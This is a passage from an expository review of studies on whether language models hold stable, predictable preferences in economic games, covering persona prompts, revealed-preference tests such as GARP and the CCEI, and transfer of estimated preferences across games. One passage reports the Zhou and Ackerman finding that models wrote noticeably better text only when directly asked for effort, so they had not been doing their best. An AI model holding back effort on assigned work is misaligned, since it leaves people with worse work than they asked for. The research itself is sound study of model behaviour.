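| **Grok 4.20** | 14% | 65% | 58% | 95% |

With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when called selfish, as one would expect, but Qwen and Grok did not at any penalty size. Claude's overall cooperation rate had looked fairly steady across penalty sizes partly because the rates for its two personas moved in opposite directions.

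Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have interpreted "cooperative" differently. In the interrogation story, a cooperative suspect might be one who helps the police by betraying an accomplice. If so, Qwen was following its instruction closely, but not in the sense the experimenters intended. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, showed the expected pattern throughout, cooperating 58 points more under the cooperative persona at the small scales and 68 points more at the larger ones.

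For Claude and Gemini 3.5, the same word seems to have shifted play in one direction when the penalties were small and in the other when they were large. A fixed misunderstanding can't explain this reversal. Nor can a fixed bonus for acting in character, which would work like a fixed dislike of betraying an accomplice. In a single round, the effect of such a bonus could fade as the penalties grow, but it could not reverse. The persona's effect on GPT did fade.

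This is harder to explain away than a change that follows a new persona, because the role and the story were the same at every scale. Under Andrews's rule, the choices belong to one player. But the rates pool all five languages, including the two with flawed prompts. The game also lasted ten rounds, so some of the change could reflect how partners reacted to each other. The format of the numbers probably doesn't explain all of the change, since Gemini 3.5's cooperation rate changed by only about one point when Han and colleagues wrote the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two.

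### Personas that work as intended

Other studies have found that models mostly act as their personas suggest. Phelps and Russell prompted three versions of GPT-3.5 with descriptions of altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive people, and used neutral descriptions as a control. The models played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four kinds of programmed partner.

| Role | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Giving in the dictator game |
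|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 67% | 44% |
| **Cooperative** | 62% | 38% |
| **Control** | 56% | 18% |
| **Selfish** | 41% | 5% |
| **Competitive** | 34% | 3% |

The order is what a person would expect in both games. Phelps and Russell hold that a model has no character until a prompt supplies one, which is close to the idea that each persona makes a new player. But the prompt also told the model to make decisions consistent with its role, so the result mainly shows that GPT-3.5 could translate a description into moves. Even so, the results fully supported only three of their ten predictions. For example, they expected cooperative personas to cooperate less with a partner who always defected than with one who defected first and then copied their moves, but they found no significant difference.

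A persona may also have less influence when the game is complicated. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) had four models set priorities for a board game about world conquest, such as how readily to attack a stronger neighbor. When the models set these priorities directly, fifty personas led to only small differences. The personas had a clearer effect when the models first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a formula turned their answers into priorities. With this second method, personas associated with strategic thinking also played better. However, the researchers chose which answers would affect which priorities, so they built in part of the link between persona and play.

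Whether personas change behavior therefore depends on the model and the task. Cook and colleagues also found that fictional personas explained most of the variation in one model's offers but very little in six others'. Models often change their behavior as instructed, though there are striking exceptions. The least-studied question is whether a model behaves consistently under each persona, although the dispute depends most on the answer.

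### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better experiment would compare how random sampling, paraphrasing and changing the role affect budget choices made without an opponent. The experimenter would write several roles, paraphrase each one several times, and run every prompt repeatedly. Before the runs, judges would decide which texts were paraphrases, so that nobody could later reclassify a wording as a new role because its results were inconvenient.

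The analyst would then calculate the CCEI for choices pooled from repeats of one prompt, from paraphrases of one role, and from different roles. Each pool must contain the same number of choices from the same budgets, because adding choices can lower a CCEI but never raise it. If paraphrases score as high as repeats and different roles score much lower, a role is a player in Andrews's sense. If paraphrases score as low as different roles, no player persists from one wording to another, which would largely support the skeptics. High scores for all the pools would mean that one utility function fits the model's choices in every role, provided the budgets were varied enough that random choices would score low.

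The same experiment could test claims about what makes outcomes different. Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying home, but a model can be asked to choose between two stories. Suppose a model defects against rivals but not against friends, and a defender attributes this to a dislike of betraying friends. The experimenter can ask the model whether it would rather get 5 points while a friend gets nothing or 5 points while a rival gets nothing. If it is indifferent, the defender needs another explanation.

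Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 several descriptions of each role and varied details such as capital letters, the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. They estimated that a prompt one standard deviation above the average for its role had about 2.7 times the odds of cooperation. Replacing a competitive role with an altruistic one multiplied the odds by about 3.5, at least for one version of GPT-3.5 facing a partner that opened with a defection. So the variation within a role was nearly as large as the difference between opposite roles. However, some prompts differed in more than wording, because asking for an explanation changes the task. The study also used only one set of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so it can't show whether a single utility function would fit each role.

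## Whether preferences measured in one setting predict moves in another

A utility function is of little use to game theory if it fits only choices already recorded. The most demanding test is to predict moves in a new game, because the analyst must specify the preferences before seeing the moves. Andreoni and Miller tried to do this for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why new games are harder than new questions

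The study of mixed rankings hid some answers and predicted them from the rest. This is an easier test than predicting across settings, because a habit specific to one task can make the hidden answers predictable but be no help in predicting moves in another task.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted several methods to data on how some groups of people value gambles, then tested them on another group. Their score is the error in the new group divided by the smallest error that any method achieved when fitted to that group directly, so 1 is about the best possible. For cumulative prospect theory, a theory of risky choice in which people distort probabilities, 90% of the scores fell between 1.02 and 2.62. For a flexible machine-learning algorithm the range was 1.02 to 6.42, although such algorithms had done slightly better within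 most groups. The difference almost disappeared when every group had faced the same gambles. The economic theory was therefore most useful when the choices were new, as they are for an analyst facing a new game.

Individual people often fail this kind of test. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same 61 people play four games and used two of them to estimate each person's dislike of inequality. In one of those two, each person chose between keeping 20 dollars, with nothing for the other player, and splitting the money so that both got *x* dollars, for every whole number *x* up to 20. The Fehr–Schmidt function values the unequal outcome at 20 − 20*g*, where *g* measures the dislike of being ahead. Someone who accepts 14 dollars each but nothing lower therefore has a *g* of about 0.3. In the study's sequential prisoner's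 dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 14 dollars. Defecting on a cooperator pays the defector 17 and the cooperator 7, which is worth 17 − 10*g* to the defector. So anyone with a *g* above 0.3 should return cooperation.

Estimates of this kind predicted group behavior fairly well but explained very little of individuals' behavior. Each person played each game only once, so noise may account for part of the poor fit for individuals. With a language model, an experimenter can reduce the noise by repeating a game hundreds of times.

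### Three games and a scripted partner

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict moves in another, using three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games and answered a separate set of elicitation tasks. A game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, the model and its partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10 at the same time.

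- **Public goods game.** The number is a contribution. A contributed token returns part of its value to the contributor and pays something to the other player as well. Contributions also help or harm the environment, depending on the scenario.
- **Collective-risk dilemma.** If the two contributions together fall short of a threshold, a loss may occur. It destroys some or all of the tokens that the players kept that round and harms the environment.
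- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** The number is the effort a player puts into extracting from a shared stock. Effort pays less when the total is high, and the stock collapses if it falls too low. The environmental outcome is the change in the stock.

The partner followed a fixed rule, such as always contributing 5 or copying the model's previous move. The prompt disclosed this rule, which removes most of the uncertainty about what the model believed its partner would do. The environmental outcome never added to anyone's tokens, so a model that gave up tokens to protect the environment showed a preference for that outcome itself.

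### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues describe all the choices with what they call the Preference-Behavior Model, which combines a utility function with several kinds of error. Apart from a constant that sets the unit, the utility function is

*U* = *w*[(1 − *h*)*X* + *hY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*,

where *X* and *Y* are the total tokens of the language model and its partner, and *E* is the environmental outcome. The weight *w* measures concern for tokens, and *h* is the share of that concern that goes to the partner's tokens. The weight *q* measures dislike of inequality and is negative for a player who wants a larger gap. The weight on the environment is *v*. The sizes of *w*, *q* and *v* add up to 1, because only their ratios affect which action is best.

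In a one-round public goods game with no environmental consequences, the model plays with a partner who always contributes 5 tokens. Each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives the other player 0.8. If the model contributes *x*, it ends with 14 − 0.4*x* tokens and the partner with 8 + 0.8*x*. Contributing nothing leaves them with 14 and 8, while contributing everything leaves them with 10 and 16. If *q* is zero, the model should contribute everything when *h* is above one third and nothing when it is below.

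Selfish players may also contribute when the game has several rounds. Suppose the partner copies the model's previous contribution. Each token the model contributes then lowers its payoff by 0.4 tokens now and raises it by 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes in every round except the last, while one who looks only at the current round never contributes. A player who weighs both players' payoffs equally contributes in every round. Comparing moves across rounds can therefore help to distinguish selfishness from poor planning.

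The Preference-Behavior Model allows for five departures from perfect play.

| Departure | Parameter | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Discounting** | *δ* | Later rounds count for less |
| **Short planning** | *ω* | With probability *ω*, the player considers only the current round |
| **Imprecision** | *β* | The logit choice rule makes worse actions less likely but not impossible |
| **Repetition** | *b* | The previous action becomes more or less attractive, whatever its value |
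| **Lapses** | *ε* | With probability *ε*, the player picks one of the eleven actions at random |

The probability of an action is then

(1 − *ε*)[(1 − *ω*)*P*(planning ahead) + *ωP*(current round only)] + *ε*/11,

where each *P* is a logit probability that includes the pull toward repetition.

For any combination of preference weights and error parameters, this formula gives the probability of the moves a model made. Abels and colleagues combined that probability with a prior, which describes how plausible each combination was before they saw any moves. Their prior treated all preference weights equally and favored nearly error-free play. The result is a range of plausible combinations rather than one best fit. They estimated preferences and errors together because either can explain the same move. A low first contribution might come from a low *h* or from a failure to look ahead, and the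 estimate of *h* should stay uncertain as long as both explanations fit the data.

The scenarios varied the returns, the number of rounds, the environmental stakes, the partner's rule and each player's initial earnings. Each game had 500 scenarios. Every model played 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once, so each combination of model, game and persona prompt produced about 1,400 plays.

### Generous choices and selfish moves

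Most of the elicitation tasks came from research on people. A model chose between divisions of tokens, spent budgets like those Andreoni and Miller used, or gave up tokens for an environmental cause. The fifteen kinds of task had 220 menus in total. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the answers, allowing only for errors from imprecision and lapses.

Without a persona prompt, all three models gave the recipient about as much weight as themselves in the elicitation tasks, so *h* was close to one half. In all three games, *h* was close to zero. For the one-round example above, the elicitation estimates imply a contribution of 10, while the game estimates imply a contribution of 0. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games. This weight was near zero for every model in the resource game, though it stayed somewhat higher in the collective-risk dilemma.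 The models gave inequality almost no weight in either setting.

Poor planning could distort the comparison, so the researchers also used the elicitation estimates to predict moves in final rounds, where there are no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than the estimates implied. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. A habit of repeating earlier moves could still affect a final round, but some of the games had only one round, so there was no earlier move to repeat.

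The partner often still did well, because self-interest can also lead to cooperation. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk dilemma is 10, the partner contributes 4, and players who miss the threshold have a 90 percent chance of losing everything. A player who contributes 6 keeps 4 tokens for certain, while one who contributes nothing keeps 1 on average. A selfish player therefore contributes, which also protects the partner's tokens.

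For these three models, preferences measured without an opponent's decision give misleading forecasts, even for games where the partner's rule is known. Removing that decision had looked like the simplest way to measure a player's preferences.

The cause of the gap is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. The models answered the elicitation tasks with reasoning effort set to low. If they reasoned more in the games, the extra care could explain part of the gap. The recipient in an elicitation task was passive, whereas the partner in a game had its own tokens and followed a rule. "The environment" meant a donation or a retired emission permit in the tasks but an abstract number of units in the games. Models may also have recognized the dictator tasks from published research, as Cook and colleagues suspected. Abels and colleagues suggest that behavior may also depend on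 how many objectives compete in one decision.

### Personas across the three games

In the other conditions, a persona prompt specified what the model should value. The 24 profiles were different combinations of concern for the model's own tokens, concern for the partner's tokens, a liking or dislike of inequality, and concern for the environment. In one profile the model was supposed to value nothing, so only the other 23 provided a definite target for the estimates.

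Across these profiles, the correlation between the instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. The models followed the general direction of their instructions. But many of the targets were extremes, which are easy to tell apart, so the correlations could be high even if the estimates for intermediate targets were far off. The table compares some of the targets with the average estimates.

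| Instructed weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's share of concern for tokens** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Partner's share of concern for tokens** | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| **Tokens** | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| **Tokens** | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| **Tokens** | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| **Inequality (negative = wants a gap)** | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
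| **Inequality (negative = wants a gap)** | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

The models played the games almost the same way with a weight of one third on tokens as with a weight of one half. A developer could therefore rely on a persona prompt to make an agent selfish or generous, but not to set an exact trade-off between two goals.

Even an extreme instruction did not always carry over from one game to another. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the resource game. If all the remaining weight were on tokens, one environmental unit would be worth about 66 tokens in the collective-risk dilemma and less than one token in the resource game. In the resource game, the models may have given up environmental benefits for money, or they may have misjudged how extraction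 affects the stock over several rounds. The choices in this game may also have distinguished the two goals poorly, since restraint often protects earnings as well as the stock.

### Predicting one game from another

To test whether the estimated preferences did more than summarize the observed moves, Abels and colleagues first used them to predict moves in new scenarios of the same game. The full Preference-Behavior Model predicted better than a version that kept the instructed preferences and estimated only the errors, and better than one that estimated the preferences but assumed almost perfect play. Estimating both preferences and errors therefore improved the predictions, and the language models departed from their instructions regularly enough for those departures to be predictable.

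The harder test used all the preference and error estimates from one game, without adjustment, to predict moves in another. The benchmark was a player who followed the instructed preferences almost perfectly. The transferred estimates usually predicted the model's action at least as well as the benchmark did. They did better in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma and slightly worse in a few others, such as Muse's transfer from the resource game to the public goods game. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game shares features with the other two.

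The transferred estimates also assigned more probability to the moves that occurred, but this is weaker evidence about preferences. The benchmark gives almost no probability to any action except the best one, so each unexpected move sharply lowers its score, and any reasonable allowance for errors would raise it. The accuracy comparison is fairer because random errors don't change which action a prediction ranks first. A better benchmark would combine the instructed preferences with the errors estimated in the other game. If the estimated preferences still predicted more accurately, the improvement would have to come from the preferences.

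The published transfer scores also average over the 23 personas with a target. They show that an agent whose prompt supplies its goals pursues similar goals in related games, which is useful to anyone who deploys such agents. They provide less evidence about the preferences a model has when nobody assigns any. The main evidence for that case is that *h* was near zero in all three games.

Abels and colleagues list other limits. They used one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they can't tell how much a paraphrase would change the estimates. The interactions were short, and the partners never adapted to the model or hid their rule. The method also doesn't guarantee a unique division between preferences and errors.

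Whether a test includes partners who adapt may matter a good deal. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in trust games, in which one player decides how much to entrust to another, who decides how much to return. In a single interaction, the models placed trust much as people do. But their reactions to a partner's behavior or to new rules looked random, although ChatGPT-4 did somewhat better with a persona. These models are old, but the results show how a player could value outcomes consistently and still respond to other players too erratically for an analyst to predict its moves.

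### Stated preferences and neutral answers

Asking a model what it values would take much less work than estimating its preferences from thousands of moves. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated preferences with their choices in medical diagnosis. Suppose a model states that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it must either diagnose the illness or rule it out, it should diagnose whenever the probability of illness is above 10 percent. If it diagnoses only above 25 percent, its choices imply that a missed illness is three times as bad. All the models tested had difficulty describing the trade-off implied by their own diagnoses and adopting one specified in the prompt. The trade-offs estimated from choices described the models' decisions substantially better than the stated ones.

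The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on the answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. The stated rankings came from comparing the values in the abstract, and the revealed rankings came from choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. The study measured agreement between the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

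When models had to pick a side in both settings, agreement varied widely. It rose markedly when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A plausible reason is that forced answers can be arbitrary. A model may consistently rank truthfulness above creativity but have no stable preference between privacy and respect. If it is forced to choose between those two, its answer may depend on word order and distort its ranking.

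When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models answered neutrally so often that the revealed ranking rested on the few choices that remained, so the drop doesn't show that they acted against their stated values.

Forced choices are closer to what happens in a game, where a player has to move and can't answer that it depends. Neutral answers still matter, though, because they could reflect either indifference or the lack of any ranking. An indifferent player values both options equally, so a small bonus added to one of them should settle the choice. If a model still gives a neutral answer after the bonus, it may have no ranking of the two options, which would violate completeness. Mahajan and colleagues didn't add such bonuses, so their results don't distinguish between the two.

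They tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. The effect was inconsistent and often negative, and agreement fell for the Claude models they tested. The list of sixteen values may have been too long to guide a single choice.

### Preferred outcomes as rewards

A preference might also predict how well a model works toward an outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used pairwise choices to estimate how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The estimated utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

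The reward made no reliable difference to the quality of the text. Judges who didn't know the condition preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, not counting ties. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort, judges preferred the resulting text 77 percent of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. This weakens a possible defense of stable preferences, which is that effort is no burden to a model and so it has no reason to write worse for a smaller reward.

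Here, preferences measured in choices clearly failed to predict the quality of a model's work, but this result doesn't test whether they predict moves in a game. A move in a game selects among outcomes, as a pairwise choice does, while writing a better essay only improves the odds of winning against unknown competitors. Still, the result shows that a model's coherent ranking doesn't necessarily show up in everything it does.

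### The same payoffs as a game and as a menu

Defenders of a stable utility function can cite the games, which had different incentives but yielded similar preferences for most personas. But a single function over payoffs doesn't also cover the elicitation tasks. To include those tasks, defenders would have to argue that tokens for a passive recipient and tokens for an active partner are different outcomes, as Maurice's two ways of staying home were, and then show that this distinction predicts new choices.

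A skeptic would expect the gap between tasks and games and the environmental persona's uneven performance, but would still have to explain why estimates from one game were informative about another. Similar wording may partly explain this, since every scenario presented the choice as a contribution or an effort in a community, but it can't fully explain it because the predictions also had to follow payoffs that changed between scenarios.

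The view that combines preferences with errors fits these results most easily. Allowing for errors improved the predictions, and preferences measured in one game predicted moves in similar games, while those measured in the elicitation tasks did not. This explanation is weaker because nobody specified in advance that the three games would count as one context and the elicitation tasks as another.

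A simple experiment could narrow the dispute. In the one-round public goods game described above, the eleven possible contributions lead to eleven pairs of payoffs, ranging from 14 for the model and 8 for the partner to 10 for the model and 16 for the partner. The experimenter can offer the same eleven pairs as a menu in a dictator game. Any player with a strict ranking of payoff pairs has to choose the same pair in both versions, whatever the shape of its utility function. If a model repeatedly contributes nothing in the game but picks 10 and 16 from the menu, its preferences can't depend on the payoffs alone, and we can conclude this without estimating *h*.

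The experimenter could then turn the menu into the game one feature at a time, by giving the recipient its own tokens, adding the partner's rule, changing the story or raising the reasoning effort. If the difference disappears once the model reasons equally hard in both versions, the elicitation answers were probably careless and one utility function may still be enough. If the difference depends on whether the partner acts, the analyst can add that feature to the utility function and use it to predict a game not used in the estimate. If the difference appears or disappears when the prompt is paraphrased, the skeptics are right about these models.

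A test of predictions in a new game should use models without personas, several wordings and opponents that adapt. The utility function should also predict moves better than a simple rule, such as expecting a model to contribute the same share of its tokens as before, since a game theorist would otherwise have no reason to use the function.

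## How much a passed or failed test proves

Simple rules are a problem for the consistency tests as well as for predictions. A player can satisfy GARP without comparing any outcomes by spending half its budget on each side every time. In the twelve-token example, this rule produces player B's choices, (6,3) at prices (1,2) and (3,6) at prices (2,1). The rule satisfies GARP at any prices because it always picks the affordable bundle with the largest product of the two quantities. A player who compared bundles and maximized that product would make the same choices from every budget, so budget data alone can't distinguish the two players.

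The equivalent in a game is a player that always cooperates. It maximizes a trivial utility function that assigns 1 to cooperating and 0 to defecting, whatever the payoffs. Varying the payoffs makes other explanations harder to defend. Against a known cooperator, a player that still cooperates when the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 10 would have to value the other's points at least 7/3 times as much as its own. If defecting would give each player 4 points and cooperating would give each 3, no utility function that rises with both players' points can explain cooperation.

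A habit may even explain one of the best scores on record. Chen and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 bought less of whatever became more expensive, but a player that always spent half its points on each side would do the same. The utility functions they fitted suggest a slightly different rule, since the estimates in all four domains are close to √*x* + √*y*, where *x* and *y* are the two quantities. A player with this function divides its points in proportion to what one point buys on each side. If a point buys 0.8 dollars on one side and 0.2 on the other, the player spends 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. Chen and colleagues printed two sample answers for these returns, and the model chose 80 and 20 in one and 75 and 25 in the other. A real preference between meat and tomatoes would be unlikely to follow the same function as patience and generosity, and people's estimates did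 differ between domains.

An experimenter can test whether a model is following a rule or a preference by changing something that would affect only the rule. Rewording the prices is one such change, and it altered GPT-3.5's choices. But if GPT-3.5 had divided its points in proportion to the new numbers, it would have chosen equal quantities and had a perfect CCEI, so this rule can't be the whole explanation.

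Habits can also look like equilibrium play. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play matching pennies, in which the row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ. In the symmetric version, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each action half the time. As row players with reasoning turned on, the models did so on average. But Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, and the models nearly always picked whichever came first. Gemma 4 31B did this in all 1,440 answers.

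Foster then made the row player's prize for matching on one of the actions four times as large. In equilibrium, the row player should still choose each action half the time, because its choices have to keep the column player indifferent and the column player's prizes haven't changed. Instead, the models chose the action with the larger prize at least 95 percent of the time. People had done the same in an earlier experiment.

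### How often random choices fail

A passed test is more informative if a player without preferences would probably have failed it. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual way of measuring this to Gary Becker's 1962 work on consumers who choose at random from their budgets. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure a test's power, which is how often random choices violate the axiom.

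The twelve-token example has very little power. Suppose a random chooser is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 12 tokens on itself. At prices (1,2), buying *s* points for itself leaves (12 − *s*)/2 points for the other player. At prices (2,1), the same bundle would cost

2*s* + (12 − *s*)/2 = 6 + 1.5*s*.

This is within the budget only if *s* is at most 4, which happens a third of the time. By symmetry, the bundle from the second choice is within the first budget a third of the time. A violation requires both, so random choosers fail only one ninth of the time, or 11 percent.

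Random choosers are more likely to fail a test with more choices. If the player makes ten choices at each of the two price pairs, they fail with probability (1 − (2/3)¹⁰)², or about 97 percent. The test can reveal a contradiction only if the budgets cross, so that each offers something the other doesn't. Doubling the number of tokens at the same prices doesn't make them cross. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which applies Bronars's method to several tests, the chance that random choices pass ranges from 43 percent for one partial test to about one in ten million for a full one.

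Andrews suggests that GARP could be a stricter test in richer settings than the two-good one Chen and colleagues used. However, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of choices, GARP's restrictions weaken exponentially as the number of goods grows.

In the twelve-token example, one price doubles and the other halves between the two choices. A bundle with spending split evenly over the two goods costs 12 × (2 + 1/2)/2 = 15 tokens at the other choice's prices, which is over budget. With many goods, if half the prices double and the rest halve, random spending will usually be split fairly evenly between the two groups, so neither bundle is likely to be affordable at the other's prices. If every division of the tokens is equally likely, two random choices violate GARP 11 percent of the time with two goods, about 2 percent with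 ten and 0.4 percent with twenty.

High power in Bronars's sense means only that a test usually detects random choice. Nearly all random choosers failed Chen and colleagues' test, but when the researchers built simulated players from choices that GPT-3.5 had made, only 7.9 to 26.3 percent violated GARP. Perhaps all the runs shared one utility function, so mixing their choices rarely created a contradiction. But a player that imitated typical answers without keeping track of its own would also usually pass.

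Two test designs can also give different results for a player who switches between two sets of preferences, even if random choosers would fail both equally often. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes such a player choosing among three goods. The player has a CCEI of about 0.2 on one pair of budgets and satisfies GARP on another. Swapping the first two goods turns one pair into the other, so random choosers would fail equally often on both. A model that switches between preferences could likewise pass or fail depending on the prices it faced.

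### What the CCEI measures

Echenique's main criticism is of the common interpretation of the CCEI as a measure of how much income a player wasted, an interpretation Harbaugh and colleagues also used. Waste means paying more than necessary to achieve something, but no utility function fits choices that violate GARP, so it is unclear what the player was trying to achieve.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with a more careful reading. A score of 0.9 means that, under the best-fitting well-behaved utility function, the player overspent by about 10 percent in its worst choice. The score does not measure waste across all choices. Player A has a CCEI of 0.75. If it prefers (2,5) to (5,2), its first choice wasted nothing, and its second cost 12 tokens when 9 would have bought something better. In that case it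 wasted 3 of its 24 tokens, or an eighth of its total budget, rather than the quarter that a CCEI of 0.75 might suggest.

Even on the more careful reading, the CCEI isn't a good measure of how stable preferences are. Echenique compares two shoppers who have the same two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice uses the first set in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates between the two, yet both score 0.8. A language model that departed from its usual preferences once could therefore get the same score as one that changed them at every prompt. The index can also depend heavily on a single extreme choice, so one misread price may produce a very low score.

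The CCEI can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. Suppose a player in the twelve-token example picks (4,4) at prices (1,2), where (5,2) would have cost only 9 tokens. This reveals a strict preference for (4,4). At prices (2,1) it picks (5,2), although (4,4) would also have cost exactly 12. This reveals a weak preference for (5,2), which completes a forbidden cycle. For any *e* below 1, the second choice no longer reveals a preference, because 12 is more than 12*e*, so the cycle disappears and the CCEI is 1. This is how eighteen of Andreoni and Miller's students could violate an axiom while only four had a CCEI below 1.

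Andrews proves that these exact ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the player spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that choice's prices and income. The last condition can fail when a model sees its earlier answers. Ties could also occur if the experimenter rounds the prices or the model favors round numbers.

### Recognizing a textbook game

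A model can also give a consistent answer because it recognizes the game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for relying on named games whose solutions appear thousands of times in training text, since a model may just associate the name with an action. The study therefore uses newly generated payoff tables, which no model can have memorized.

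Action labels alone can have a large effect on a model's choices. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the payoffs changed. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, the choices of all four models became mixed and noisy. The models may have been reciting an answer under the original labels, but the result doesn't prove it, because the word "cooperate" also marks one action as the friendly one. Either way, an experimenter who used only the original labels would have recorded almost perfectly consistent choices from the larger models.

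*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tried to separate memory from calculation by changing payoffs so that the well-known result was no longer profitable. In the changed ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so a player who wants more points should reject every offer below 40. Bin Tareaf gave a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, to twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

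Only the model with special training in reasoning put its threshold at 40. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another had a threshold only in the changed game and put it where people usually do in the original game. That last result looks most like recitation, while the others could reflect confusion. The overall rejection rate would not have shown these differences, because it depends on which offers a model happens to receive.

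Cook and colleagues suspected that their models were recalling published research, but they did not try to separate this knowledge from the models' preferences. The two may be hard to separate even in principle, since a model could have learned its preferences from the same texts.

### Failures that the experiment created

A failed test needs as much scrutiny as a passed one, because a fault in the experiment can look like an odd preference. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found several such faults in the first release of their own study. The data cover 1,855 interactions among seven models playing a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two word games and an auction.

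Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and models that reason at length often reached the limit before giving a move. The parser, which reads the move from the model's text, then recorded a fixed move without marking the answer as missing. Kimi K2 Thinking was affected most.

| Game | Inserted move | Share of Kimi K2's moves | What the model appeared to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing game** | Claim the lowest number | 99.5% | A player that never bluffs |
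| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | 78% | A calculating defector |
| **Auction** | Bid half the item's value | About 89% | A perfect equilibrium bidder |

The first release described Kimi K2 as a model that timed its defections strategically. The inserted moves also distorted the averages. In the recorded data, which included those moves, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 90 percent in the first two rounds to 76 percent in the last five. When only real answers are counted, it fell from about 95 to 90 percent.

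In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Players also decide which claims they will challenge. A challenger takes 4 points from a player who bluffed, but gives 2 points to a player who was honest. Challenging a claim therefore breaks even when one third of such claims are bluffs, since 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and all others are honest, so players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two thirds of the time overall.

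The first release set this target at 0.340 because it used payoffs that differed from the actual game's. By the last rounds, the recorded bluff rate had fallen to 0.344, and the first release reported that the models had converged on equilibrium. But the inserted moves, which were never bluffs, had pulled the recorded rate down. Among real answers, the rate was about 0.52, well below the correct target and well above the old one.

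### A fixed rate as the best prediction

After these corrections, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several ways of predicting whether a player with a 1, 2 or 3 would bluff. They fitted each method on some games and tested it on others. The simplest method used only each language model's own bluff rate. For all five language models with enough real answers, it predicted at least as well as every equilibrium or noisy-response model they tried.

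Bluffing rates ranged from 11 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 73 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A constant rate of two thirds worked equally well for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, but only because their rates were close to it. The equilibrium incorrectly predicted which numbers they would bluff on. Claude Haiku bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3, while the equilibrium rates are 100, 100 and 0 percent.

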